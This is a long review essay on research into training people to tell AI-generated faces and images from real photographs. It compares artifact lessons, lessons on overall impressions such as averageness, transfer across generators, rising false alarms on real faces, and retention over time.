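Looking longer doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The untrained volunteers from the database took 2.3 seconds per face, considerably longer than the untrained Prolific participants, but misjudged the fakes just as badly. Trained ordinary viewers who took longer over single faces did somewhat better, but this wasn't true of trained super-recognizers, or of either group in the side-by-side test. Perhaps extra time helps mainly when people know what to look for.

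Super-recognizers may also have been using different cues. Gray and colleagues reasoned that if super-recognizers had already been noticing rendering errors, training on those errors should have helped them less than it helped other people, but it helped them at least as much. The argument is sensible but not conclusive, because untrained super-recognizers performed at chance and so had plenty of errors left to learn about. They may just have been less susceptible to whatever makes AI faces look real. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study suggesting that synthetic faces are slightly too average and that super-recognizers seem to pick up on this without being aware of it.

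Gray and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ramon, Vowels and Groh in which super-recognizers were no better than other people at spotting deepfake videos. Dunn and colleagues had found that untrained super-recognizers did better than chance on StyleGAN2 faces, but those in Gray and colleagues' experiment were at chance on StyleGAN3 faces. Gray and colleagues plausibly attribute this to improvements in the generator, but the two teams also used different sets of faces, and Kamali and colleagues noticed that the flaws in one set of StyleGAN3 faces were easier to spot than those in StyleGAN2 faces. Live Science describes super-recognizers as the top 2% on face memory tests, so training them might help a company that checks identities online but would do little for the general public.

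### No delay and no second generator

Everyone in these experiments took the test straight after the lesson. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* leaves it to future research to determine whether the effect lasts. Gray and colleagues write that their training can't count as a lasting intervention until they have done a follow-up. According to Live Science, Meike Ramon, who reviewed the paper before publication, told the researchers that measuring how much an individual improves would require testing the same people before and after.

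The design also has the weaknesses that Bray and colleagues found in Nightingale and Farid's. The trained and untrained participants were separate samples, and the lesson combined captions with feedback. However, the trained super-recognizers scored slightly lower on some of the face tests than the untrained ones, so better face recognition can't explain their advantage. In the single-face experiment, the researchers excluded 27 of 90 untrained super-recognizers for failing attention checks, but only 7 of 83 trained ones, which, if anything, should have made the untrained group look better.

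All the synthetic faces in the lesson and the test came from StyleGAN3. Participants who learned from the captions to look for a middle tooth or an odd hairline were then tested on new faces from a system that makes those errors. They did not judge any faces from another GAN or a diffusion model.

Gray and colleagues acknowledge that their lesson works only if the images contain artifacts. They describe two attempts to teach people to spot morphs, which are blended photographs of different people that let several of them use the same identity document. Robertson and colleagues left in flaws such as blurred hair and jawlines, taught people to look for them, and found an improvement. Kramer and colleagues removed those flaws, taught subtler signs such as unusually smooth skin, and found no improvement. Gray and colleagues expect that, as GANs improve, the benefit of lessons like theirs will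 similarly shrink.

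## Training on one face generator and testing on another

Gray and colleagues trained people on StyleGAN3 faces and tested them only on StyleGAN3 faces. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) also trained people on StyleGAN3 faces, but half of the fakes in their tests came from StyleGAN2. They concluded that the skill had not carried over properly to StyleGAN2, although their averages suggest that a fair amount of it did.

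### Three lessons and three tests

The 237 participants, all living in the United States, took three tests, each with 16 real faces, eight StyleGAN3 faces and eight StyleGAN2 faces. They took the first test without instruction, then had one lesson before the second and another before the third. They could enlarge any face by moving the pointer over it.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of lesson. The artifact lesson, which 75 people took, described faulty accessories, blobs or odd skin texture, and errors in the background or at its boundary with the face. Each description came with two fakes with the faulty part enlarged.

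Another 72 people took a lesson on how faces are generated. Eight times per lesson, they pressed one button to see three real faces and another to see a synthetic face supposedly made from them. A GAN doesn't blend three photographs. The program had randomly picked real faces that shared the fake's gender, race or both, so in practice people were comparing labeled real faces with a labeled fake. The remaining 90 people took both lessons each time.

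The real faces and the StyleGAN2 fakes came from a collection that Nightingale and Farid had already cleared of obvious artifacts. Chen and colleagues made the StyleGAN3 fakes themselves and threw out most of them, but deliberately ignored small details such as pupils, hair and teeth when judging quality. The StyleGAN3 fakes were therefore easier to spot, even though StyleGAN3 is the newer generator.

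### What carried over to StyleGAN2

Before any lesson, participants recognized 52.0% of the fakes and 64% of the real faces. After the first lesson they recognized 71.3% of the fakes and 59.2% of the real faces, and after the second, 70.0% and 56.8%. Overall accuracy was slightly lower after the second lesson than after the first.

Across all three tests, participants caught 78.3% of the StyleGAN3 fakes but only 50.5% of the StyleGAN2 fakes. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that skills learned on StyleGAN3 "failed to find appropriate application" to StyleGAN2. But the gap was already 31.7 percentage points in the first test, before anyone had a lesson, and it was 25.3 in the second and 26.4 in the third. It narrowed because detection of StyleGAN2 fakes, which appeared in none of the lessons, rose by more points than detection of StyleGAN3 fakes.

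Each test had equal numbers of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 fakes, so the average lies halfway between the rates for the two generators. In the first test, half the gap between those rates is about 15.9 points, so they work out to about 36% for StyleGAN2 (52.0 − 15.9) and about 68% for StyleGAN3 (52.0 + 15.9). Combining these rates with the share of real faces that people called fake gives an approximate sensitivity (d′).

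| | Before any lesson | After one lesson | After two lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 fakes called fake | 68% | 84% | 83% |
| StyleGAN2 fakes called fake | 36% | 59% | 57% |
| Real faces called fake | 36% | 41% | 43% |
| d′ for StyleGAN3 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| d′ for StyleGAN2 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

The generator rates and d′ values are calculated from group means, and Chen and colleagues did not report them. A d′ calculated this way can differ from the average of individual scores. The calculated rates average to the published 78.3% and 50.5%.

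Before the lesson, people called 36% of StyleGAN2 faces and 36% of real faces fake, so they could not tell the two apart. After one lesson, they called 59% of StyleGAN2 faces and 41% of real faces fake. If the lesson had only made them more suspicious, both figures would have risen by about the same amount. Sensitivity to StyleGAN2 fakes rose by about 0.4, roughly as much as sensitivity to StyleGAN3 fakes did.

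It was also about as accurate as Nightingale and Farid's participants, who had a tutorial and constant feedback on StyleGAN2 faces themselves. In both experiments, people got about 59% right on StyleGAN2 and real faces from the same collection. The participants and procedures differed, so the close match is partly luck, but it is hard to explain if the skill works only on the generator used in training.

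For comparison, one of the software detectors in *SciFigDetect* (2026) scored 98% on scientific figures from the generator it was trained on but 28% on figures from another.

Chen and colleagues are right that people performed poorly in absolute terms after the lesson. Someone who misses 41% of StyleGAN2 fakes and rejects 41% of real faces can't safely judge a profile picture. But whether a skill transfers depends on how much people improved.

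The kind of lesson may also have mattered. By the same arithmetic, people caught about 61% of StyleGAN2 fakes after the artifact lessons, 51% after the generation lessons and 61% after both. d′, which also accounts for false alarms, was roughly 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The combined lesson looks best, but it also gave people the most instruction. Only the difference in StyleGAN2 detection between the combined and generation lessons had much statistical support, and even that was borderline.

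### Close relatives and missing comparisons

StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 are successive versions of one system, were trained on the same collection of Flickr portraits, and make many of the same mistakes. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, had annotators look for flaws in 100 faces from each of five generators. In both StyleGAN versions, more than half of the faces with earrings had a mismatched pair, and glasses showed a similar pattern. Blurred boundaries between face and background appeared in 20% to 50% of faces from each. Odd skin patterns were common in StyleGAN3 but rare in StyleGAN2.

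Two of the three kinds of flaw in the artifact lesson were therefore worth looking for in both generators, at least in unscreened faces. This overlap could explain the transfer without any general skill. The annotated faces from GPT-5, OpenAI's chatbot, had none of these earring, glasses, boundary or skin-pattern errors. Their most common flaw was looking too perfect. A different annotator labeled each generator's faces, so some of the differences may come from the annotators, although one researcher reviewed all the labels. Someone who had learned only StyleGAN3's flaws would have much less to look for in GPT-5 faces.

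The experiment also trained people on faces from a 2021 generator and tested them on faces from a 2020 one. In practice, people need what they learn from current fakes to work on later ones. The older fakes were harder to detect, so the test wasn't easy, but it can't show what happens when a new generator removes an old flaw and introduces a different one.

Everyone in Chen and colleagues' study had a lesson, so they could not separate the effect of teaching from the effect of practice. A smaller experiment, reported in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), helps separate the two by comparing a lesson with a coffee break. The 184 participants judged 16 faces before the lesson or break and 16 more afterward. The lesson taught people to examine a face region by region and to look for flaws found in both GAN and diffusion images.

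The 89 people who had the break caught 25% of StyleGAN2 fakes before it and 24% after. The 95 who had the lesson went from 25% to 63%. They also called more real faces fake, 37% instead of 22%, but their approximate d′ for StyleGAN2 still rose from 0.1 to 0.7. Practice alone seems to do very little, so it probably doesn't explain the gains in Chen and colleagues' study either.

Rehman and colleagues also included a diffusion model. People initially caught about 90% of its faces, and the trained group improved from 89% to 95%. But the trained group also made more false alarms, leaving d′ at about 2.0, so they seem to have learned nothing new about those faces. However, each half included only four test images from each generator, and detection of the diffusion faces had little room to improve.

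Chen and colleagues tested people straight after each lesson, so their experiment can't show whether the transferred skill lasts.

### Lessons for five generators

The main experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to a broader test. It randomly assigned 524 people to one of five generators: the two StyleGAN versions, GPT-5, GRAM-HD (a later GAN) and SD3.5 (a version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion). Some people had a general lesson on all five generators, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Others had a shorter lesson on only the generator they would face in the test. The table gives the share of single faces, real and fake together, that people judged correctly before and after the lesson.

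| Generator in the test | General lesson | Lesson on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| SD3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

For StyleGAN2, the general and specific lessons worked about equally well. For SD3.5 and GPT-5, the specific lesson was clearly better, and the general one brought no gain or worsened performance. The general lesson also lowered accuracy on real faces in the StyleGAN3, SD3.5 and GPT-5 groups, while the specific lessons had no reliable effect on it. Guo and colleagues suggest that a broad lesson leads people to treat a few common flaws as signs of AI in general, even in photographs. If so, learning about one family of generators can do harm when people meet another, because it gives them more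 reasons to reject real images without helping them find the fakes.

The specific lessons had an advantage they wouldn't have outside an experiment, because they covered exactly the kind of fake people were about to see. Someone looking at a stranger's profile picture doesn't know whether to look for a StyleGAN error in the earrings or the overall polish of a GPT-5 image.

Five months later, 342 of the participants returned and retook the second test with the same images. Accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of the 20 comparisons, and the average changes ranged from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 6.4. People also did about as well on 20 new images. This is encouraging evidence that artifact lessons can last, but each combination of lesson and generator had only about 34 people left, so the study could have missed a moderate decline. Those who returned may also have been more motivated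 than those who didn't. The new fakes came from the generator each person had already faced, so the follow-up did not test whether the lessons carry over to new generators.

A strict study would train people on fakes from only one family of generators, such as GANs, then test them and an untrained group on fakes from another, such as diffusion models. No one seems to have done this with human viewers yet. Dawel, whose team trains people on StyleGAN faces, says in the University of Victoria news story *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that the researchers still have to learn whether the training works on other kinds of AI faces.

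### Growing suspicion of real faces

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the second lesson's effect on accuracy with real faces depended on its content. Between the second and third tests, that accuracy fell from 59.1% to 54% among people who had only the artifact lessons. It barely changed in the other two groups, from 56.9% to 56% with the generation lessons and from 61.7% to 60.5% with both.

The people who lost most were those who had started well. Chen and colleagues looked separately at the 101 participants who scored above the median in the first test and found these rates of accuracy on real faces:

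| Lessons | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts only | 75.8% | 62.1% | 53.7% |
| Generation only | 77.7% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Both | 78.8% | 67.0% | 69.7% |

Some of the decline would be expected without any lesson, because people who score above the median on a short test have usually been a bit lucky, and their luck tends not to repeat. But that applies to all three groups, and the other two fell by only 6 and 9 points, compared with 22 in the artifact-only group. By the end, the people in that group who had started out as good judges were calling nearly half of all real faces fake.

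Participants generally had little idea that they were doing badly on real faces. In the third test, they rated their confidence in their judgments of real faces at 80.1% on average, where 50% meant a guess, but only 56.8% of those judgments were correct.

Chen and colleagues propose that the artifact lessons caused the bias because they contained no real faces. This makes sense because a lesson that shows only flawed fakes teaches people how often fakes have a given flaw, but not how often photographs do. Real people wear odd earrings, and portrait photographers blur backgrounds on purpose. A viewer who has never seen these features in pictures labeled as real may count each one as evidence of AI, especially when enlarging the picture to look for flaws.

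The table supports this explanation only in part. After the first lesson, strong performers in the combined group, whose lesson included real faces, lost 12 points on real faces, compared with 14 points in the artifact-only group. The two groups diverged only after the second lesson. Among the weaker performers, accuracy on real faces was lowest with the generation lessons, which showed more real faces than fakes. Chen and colleagues also describe this analysis as exploratory, and it divides 101 people among three groups. Real examples may keep suspicion from growing over repeated lessons without preventing the initial increase.

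Other experiments fit this pattern but don't isolate the cause. False alarms also rose after Bray and colleagues showed people labeled fakes without labeled real faces. Rehman and colleagues illustrated flaws with synthetic faces and saw a large rise in false alarms. By contrast, in Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring's *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020), people who got feedback while judging a mix of real and fake faces caught about 10 percentage points more fakes than people who got none, and did about as well on real faces. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel tested several short lessons on 1,200 Americans and reported gains of up to 13 points with no loss of trust in real images.

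A lesson can also teach signs that a face is real. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes such a lesson, after which people caught more fakes and rejected fewer real faces. The intelligence analysts whose session included seven real photographs also became better at recognizing real images. None of these studies compared two lessons that differed only in whether they showed real faces, so they don't establish whether showing real faces helps. Still, adding real examples takes little effort, and the most useful ones are probably photographs with the same oddities that the lesson teaches people to look for in fakes.

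### People who had already seen deepfakes

Chen and colleagues also asked participants whether they had come across deepfakes before the study. The 146 who said yes, most of whom had seen them on social media, got 64.8% of their answers right, compared with 58.1% for the others. Hulzebosch and colleagues found a larger difference, about 15 points, between people with a lot of AI experience and people with little.

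Everyday exposure may teach people to spot fakes, but the cause could equally run the other way. People know they have seen a deepfake only if they noticed it or somebody told them, so those who are better at spotting fakes will remember seeing more of them. Age could also produce the link, since Guo and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 24 did better than older groups before any training, and younger people may also see more deepfakes. The 64.8% and 58.1% are averages over all three tests, so part of the difference could come from how much people gained from the lessons.

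Random assignment removes these problems. When Bray and colleagues randomly chose who would see labeled fakes, the fakes made people more suspicious but hardly better at telling fake faces from real ones. The generation lesson is more hopeful because it taught people about fakes without naming any flaws. When Chen and colleagues asked those who took it what they had learned, 54% mentioned at least one flaw from the artifact lesson. People can evidently find some artifacts on their own when they see labeled fakes next to labeled real faces, though faces on social media rarely have either label.

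## Training on overall impressions of a face

Lessons on artifacts give people nothing to look for in an AI face without visible errors. Two teams have therefore taught people how AI faces differ from real ones in the overall impression they give, such as how symmetrical or memorable they look. Both teams built on the finding that untrained people mistake some signs of an AI face for signs of a real one.

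### Why AI faces can look more human than photographs

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, asked 124 White American adults to judge 50 StyleGAN2 faces and 50 photographs, all of White people and free of obvious artifacts. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was −0.49, almost the same as that of the untrained ordinary viewers Gray and colleagues tested with StyleGAN3 faces. Four of the five faces most often judged human were AI, and four of the five most often judged AI were real.

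This effect, AI hyperrealism, depended on race. In Miller and colleagues' reanalysis of Nightingale and Farid's first experiment, people judged 69.5% of White AI faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of White real faces. For other races, they judged 50.5% of AI faces and 51.3% of real faces to be human. About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were White, which may be why its White faces are especially convincing.

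Miller and colleagues based their explanation on "face-space", an imaginary map in which each direction represents one way faces vary. The average face is in the middle, with ordinary faces near it and unusual ones further out. People tend to find faces near the middle familiar and attractive but hard to remember, because so many others resemble them. A generator learns which features are common in its training photographs and tends to reproduce them, so its faces should lie closer to the middle than real ones. Viewers may then mistake generated faces for real ones because they look typical and familiar.

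To test this, the researchers had another 610 people rate the same faces, each on one of 14 qualities, without telling them that any were AI. They then compared how AI and real faces differed on each quality with how the first group had used it. The main results were:

| Quality | AI faces compared with real ones | How untrained viewers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | Better proportioned | Wrongly, as a sign of a real face |
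| Familiarity | More familiar | Wrongly, as a sign of a real face |
| Memorability | Less memorable | Wrongly, as a sign of a real face |
| Attractiveness | More attractive | Correctly, as a sign of AI |
| Symmetry | More symmetrical | Correctly, as a sign of AI |
| Distinctiveness | Less distinctive | Hardly at all |
| Smooth skin | No clear difference | As a sign of AI, though it was uninformative |

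The three misread qualities had a larger combined effect than the ones people used correctly, and proportion mattered most. Viewers hardly used distinctiveness, so they seem to have responded more to impressions that accompany averageness than to averageness itself. About half of the overall tendency to judge AI faces as human remained after the researchers accounted for all 14 qualities, so other factors must also contribute.

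A computer program that received only the ratings sorted 94% of the faces correctly. People's ordinary impressions therefore contain enough information to tell StyleGAN2 faces from real ones, even though people don't know how to use it. But a human learner can't realistically expect to match the program, because it had the average of about 20 people's ratings for each quality, which is much more reliable than one person's impression. The best participant in the first experiment got 80% right.

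### Directing attention to six qualities

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) used these findings to train people. They drew participants' attention to six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They did not explicitly tell participants how to use these qualities.

All 45 participants improved on faces that were not in the training, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. The best detected AI faces almost perfectly. Dawel and colleagues ran a control study in which people took the test twice, and concluded that practice could not explain the gains. A team in Canada replicated the result online.

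The meaning of "nearly doubled" depends on whether the score includes real faces. Miller and colleagues' untrained participants judged about 43% of all faces correctly but identified only 34% of the AI faces. Doubling the overall score would raise it to about 85%, which would require people to judge real faces much better too. Doubling the share of AI faces identified would raise it to 68%, and part of that rise could come from people becoming more suspicious of faces in general.

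The confidence results suggest that participants gained some skill. Their confidence was a reasonable guide to whether they were right after the training, but not before it. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have had no reason to feel surer of their correct answers than of their mistakes. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the participants who misjudged the most AI faces tended to be the most confident.

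The Canadian participants trained for under an hour and answered faster afterwards, according to UVic, whereas Gray and colleagues' participants slowed down after learning about artifacts. Forming an overall impression takes less time than inspecting teeth and hairlines, which would make it more practical for people scrolling through profile pictures.

ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) quotes Dawel as saying that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive, and that untrained people often take these qualities for signs of a real face. Miller and colleagues' analysis supports this for proportion, but with the other qualities held constant, their participants treated symmetry and attractiveness as signs of AI. This discrepancy matters because training has to correct the mistakes people actually make.

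### Correcting the cues that people misread

The second program, DISCERN-AI, directly teaches people how to interpret each quality. According to the University of Southampton, where researchers developed it, a session lasts 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts. People first learn that well-proportioned and familiar faces are more likely to be AI-generated, while memorable ones are more likely to be real. They then learn to use cues they tend to overlook, treating polished, high-quality images as a sign of AI and distinctive faces as a sign of a real person. Finally, they learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles.

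The lesson also includes practice. The University of Southampton's project plan called for several blocks of mixed real and AI faces, with each block focused on one feature. Participants would guess whether each face was real or AI-generated and then learn the answer, so they would also see real faces with the feature.

*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 participants in total, all using StyleGAN2 faces. The researchers preregistered their plans for each experiment. In the first, people took a test before and after the lesson. In the second, people did either the lesson or a control task before the test. In the last two, people did either a shortened lesson or a control task, then took a test straight away and a surprise test 20 days later.

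In all four experiments, people without the lesson judged AI faces to be real more often than they did real faces. After the lesson, people told the two apart better than chance, and they still did after 20 days. They identified more fakes and mistook fewer real faces for fakes, so greater suspicion can't explain the improvement.

Correcting a cue that people read backwards can help them both catch AI faces and accept real ones. Someone who takes good proportions as a sign that a face is real will accept many AI faces and reject real people with uneven features. Reversing the rule makes that person more likely to judge both groups correctly. But teaching people to spot artifacts mostly gives them new reasons to call something fake.

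The 20-day result is good evidence of retention, but being above chance after 20 days doesn't mean that people kept the whole gain. If a group went from a d′ of −0.5 to 0.6 after the lesson and then fell to 0.2, it would still be above chance, despite having lost more than a third of its improvement. (These numbers are invented.)

Lessons on overall impressions aren't the only ones people retain. Guo and colleagues found little decline five months after artifact lessons. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, however, people lost gains within two weeks of lessons on general images. These studies used different lessons, images and tests, so they can't show which approach lasts longest.

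### Whether AI faces are always unusually average

Dawel and colleagues argue that their approach may be more durable than artifact lessons because it targets biases "inherent to generative AI". There is some logic to this, since developers try to remove malformed ears but have less reason to remove good proportions or an attractive face, which many users want. If generators produce average faces because they learn common patterns, new generators might produce them too.

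Ivory and Nightingale (2026) tested part of this claim in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness in Synthetic Faces*. They compared 400 real faces with 400 from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. A program located 478 points on each face, and they measured how far these points lay from those of the average real face of the same gender and race. Both kinds of AI face were more average than the real ones, and faces from the two generators did not differ reliably in averageness.

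However, the difference in averageness was small, with AI faces on average about half a standard deviation closer to the middle. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, someone judging by distance alone, even with perfect measurements, would classify only about 60% of faces correctly. The most average of all 1,200 faces belonged to a real man, and the least average was generated by Firefly.

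Averageness was also unrelated to how accurately people had judged the faces, whatever their source, gender or race. If averageness alone made AI faces convincing, the most average ones should have fooled people more often. The finding counts against this simplest explanation of hyperrealism, but it doesn't rule out people learning to use averageness as a cue.

Some people apparently already use averageness to identify AI faces. In *Too good to be true* (2026), Dunn and colleagues measured averageness with neural networks designed to identify people, and these also placed AI faces nearer the middle of face-space than real ones. Super-recognizers, the group that Gray and colleagues trained on artifacts, were more likely to judge a face AI if it lay close to the middle, but other participants were not. These networks can respond to more than the positions of facial landmarks, which may be why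 the two studies reached different results.

In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) showed 54 people real faces and AI faces from the website Generated Photos, and later asked them to pick the face they had seen from a pair. Participants recognized 72.9% of the AI faces and 66.6% of the real ones, which suggests that the AI faces were more memorable.

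But this advantage came entirely from pairs of one AI face and one real face. In these pairs, participants chose correctly 79.8% of the time when they had seen the AI face, but only 58.2% when they had seen the real one. Across these pairs, they picked the AI face about 61% of the time, although it was correct in only half. When both faces were real, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% when both were AI. AI faces may therefore have looked more familiar without being easier to remember, as Miller and colleagues' ratings would predict. *Remembering the Unreal* (Atzeni, Santirocchi and colleagues, 2026) also found poorer memory for AI faces across three studies with 198 participants.

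### Faces from other generators

Even if diffusion models also make average faces, people might need different rules to recognize those faces as synthetic. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had 172 people judge 20 real faces and 20 from Firefly. Participants judged about 74% of the real faces and only 43% of the Firefly faces to be real, so there was no hyperrealism for training to correct. Their d′ was 0.85 after a brief introduction with a few labeled examples.

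The same participants thought the Firefly faces would stand out in a crowd slightly more than the real ones (an average of 3.18 versus 3.05 on a five-point scale), the opposite of what DISCERN-AI teaches. Participants who said they had paid more attention to smooth skin were more accurate, which was not true of the other seven facial qualities. DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore smooth skin because it was uninformative with StyleGAN2 faces.

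Someone who followed the DISCERN-AI rules might therefore do worse on Firefly faces than someone with no training. Ivory and colleagues did not test this. They used only 20 Firefly faces, of several races, whereas Miller and colleagues used only White faces. Participants also rated each face's distinctiveness after deciding whether it was real, and that decision may have influenced their ratings. Still, the results suggest that how well rules about overall impressions work can also depend on the generator. Miller and colleagues had warned that some of their cues could become outdated and leave trained people overconfident.

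Researchers have reasons to test people on StyleGAN faces even though newer systems exist. In UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), Dawel argues that faces from popular tools such as ChatGPT and DALL·E don't show how realistic the most advanced face generators have become. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports that people rated diffusion faces as less realistic than GAN faces. But a fraudster can use either kind, and people rated the diffusion faces as the most trustworthy, averaging 4.70 out of 7, compared with 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.03 for real ones.

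How average AI faces look also depends partly on settings that people can change. Many GANs use a "truncation trick", which keeps the program away from rare combinations of features. This improves picture quality but reduces variety, and Ivory and Nightingale suggest that it may push GAN faces towards the average. Diffusion models don't use it. With a text-driven system, a user can ask for a crooked nose, a lopsided smile or a scar. Scientific American notes that artifacts can disappear with a different prompt, and averageness may too.

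Forgers won't always want unusual faces, though. A romance scammer may prefer a face that looks attractive and trustworthy. In five of the eight combinations of race and gender that Ivory and Nightingale studied, people rated more average StyleGAN2 faces as more trustworthy. A scammer who chose faces that look trustworthy might therefore keep the qualities that trained viewers have learned to suspect. Nobody seems to have tested how often scammers choose such faces, or how trained viewers respond to deliberately irregular AI faces.

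DISCERN-AI has shown that people can retain what they learn about StyleGAN2 faces for 20 days, but neither program has yet shown that the skill transfers to another generator. A useful next test would include Firefly faces, some made from ordinary prompts and others from prompts for unusual features. It would also include photographs of conventionally attractive real people, because people who have learned to distrust well-proportioned faces may mistake them for synthetic ones.

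## Lessons on common image errors, for the public and for intelligence analysts

Training on faces does little to help people spot a faked picture of a burning building or a politician's arrest. Two teams have taught people about errors in images of every kind. Both took their material from *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide by Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues that sorts errors into five groups, from malformed hands to unlikely scenes.

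Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel turned the guide into short online lessons for the American public, and Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues turned it into a half-hour session for US intelligence analysts. Both groups caught more fakes afterward. The teams also reported that the public trusted real photographs as much as before and that the analysts recognized them much more often, but the published numbers don't support either claim well.

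### Five short lessons

For *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, the researchers recruited 1,200 Americans online and randomly gave each person one of five lessons or none:

- **Text.** People read five hints, one for each group of errors. One hint warned of missing, extra or merged fingers.
- **Illustrated text.** The same hints came with an AI picture each and a sentence pointing out the error. In one picture, a man brushing his teeth had a reflection that used the wrong arm. The example of an unlikely scene was the pope in his puffer jacket, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 made the other four pictures.
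- **Game.** Players saw the same hints and pictures and had 30 seconds to click on each error. They earned ten points for every error they found.
- **Practice with feedback.** People judged the same five fakes and five real photographs, and learned after each answer whether they were right. Nobody told them what was wrong with the fakes.
- **Explanation.** People read a paragraph about how generators learn from millions of pictures. It gave no advice on spotting fakes.

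Everyone then judged ten new fakes and five real photographs. Half of the fakes, such as a picture of Donald Trump's arrest, had spread widely online. Two weeks later, participants judged 15 new images. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered carelessly, the researchers analyzed 1,112 participants in the first test and 764 in the second.

### What people learned

The table gives the results of the main study. The sensitivity values (d′) are calculated from the group averages, so they are approximate.

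| Lesson | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake | d′ | Fakes called fake two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 63.5% |
| Text | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 68.1% |
| Illustrated text | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | 63.6% |
| Explanation | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 64.0% |

Only the two text lessons raised detection of fakes by more than chance would explain. The illustrated version raised it by 13 percentage points, the figure Geissler and colleagues give in their summary, but people who took it also rejected more real photographs. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, their overall accuracy would have been about 77%, compared with 73% for people who had no lesson. The pictures seem to have added little skill beyond what the plain text taught. They raised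 detection of fakes by another 5.5 points and rejection of real photographs by another 3 points, which left d′ almost the same.

Practice with feedback had no effect, even though that group saw the same five fakes as the illustrated group, learned that they were fakes, and saw real photographs for comparison. Evidently a few labeled examples were not enough, and people needed someone to name the errors. Gray and colleagues' five-minute lesson also included practice with feedback, but it pointed out the artifacts too.

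Ten rounds may be too few, as Geissler and colleagues suggest. Hulzebosch and colleagues gave people feedback throughout a test of AI faces and saw an improvement. The ten-round result is therefore stronger evidence against brief practice than against feedback in general. Brief practice may even make people overconfident. The feedback group rated its confidence at 74 out of 100, compared with 68 for people without a lesson, although chance could explain this difference.

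### Two weeks later

By the second test, neither text lesson had a statistically significant advantage. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the effects "did not persist", but the illustrated group was still 4.9 points ahead of the control group, and the text group was 4.5 points ahead.

With about 125 people in each group, the study could not measure such differences precisely. If scores varied as much between people as they had in the first test, the 95% confidence interval for the illustrated group's lead (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about zero to ten points. People in that group may therefore have kept anywhere from none to most of what they learned. The interval for the text lesson is about as wide.

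There is better evidence that part of the illustrated lesson's benefit faded. Using a statistical model of both tests, Geissler and colleagues estimated that the lesson's advantage over no lesson fell by 6.9 points (interval 0.8 to 13.0), from about 12. The text lesson's advantage fell by 3.5 points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps the pictures gave people a short-lived boost and the hints produced the lasting benefit, but the study is too small to tell.

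Practice on the first test probably didn't affect these comparisons. Another 200 people spent the first session on an unrelated task about emotions. Two weeks later, they did about as well on the images as the control group, which had already taken one image test. People who came back for the second test were about five years older on average than those who dropped out, but no more accurate.

### What it takes to show that trust is unharmed

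The control group recognized 84.0% of the real photographs and the illustrated group recognized 80.0%. This difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the lesson was harmless. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can occur because there is no meaningful difference, or because the study was too small, or its data too variable, to detect one.

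An equivalence test can tell these apart, and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a psychologists' guide to using one. Researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter in either direction, which sets two limits. They then test two hypotheses, that the true difference is above the upper limit and that it is below the lower one. If they can reject both, any remaining difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole confidence interval fits between the limits.

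Tomek and colleagues describe two small groups whose heart rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.28). If a difference of up to three beats a minute is considered unimportant, the groups still fail the equivalence test, because the data are also compatible with a larger difference. The result is therefore inconclusive. With many more measurements, the same procedure can show that the groups are equivalent.

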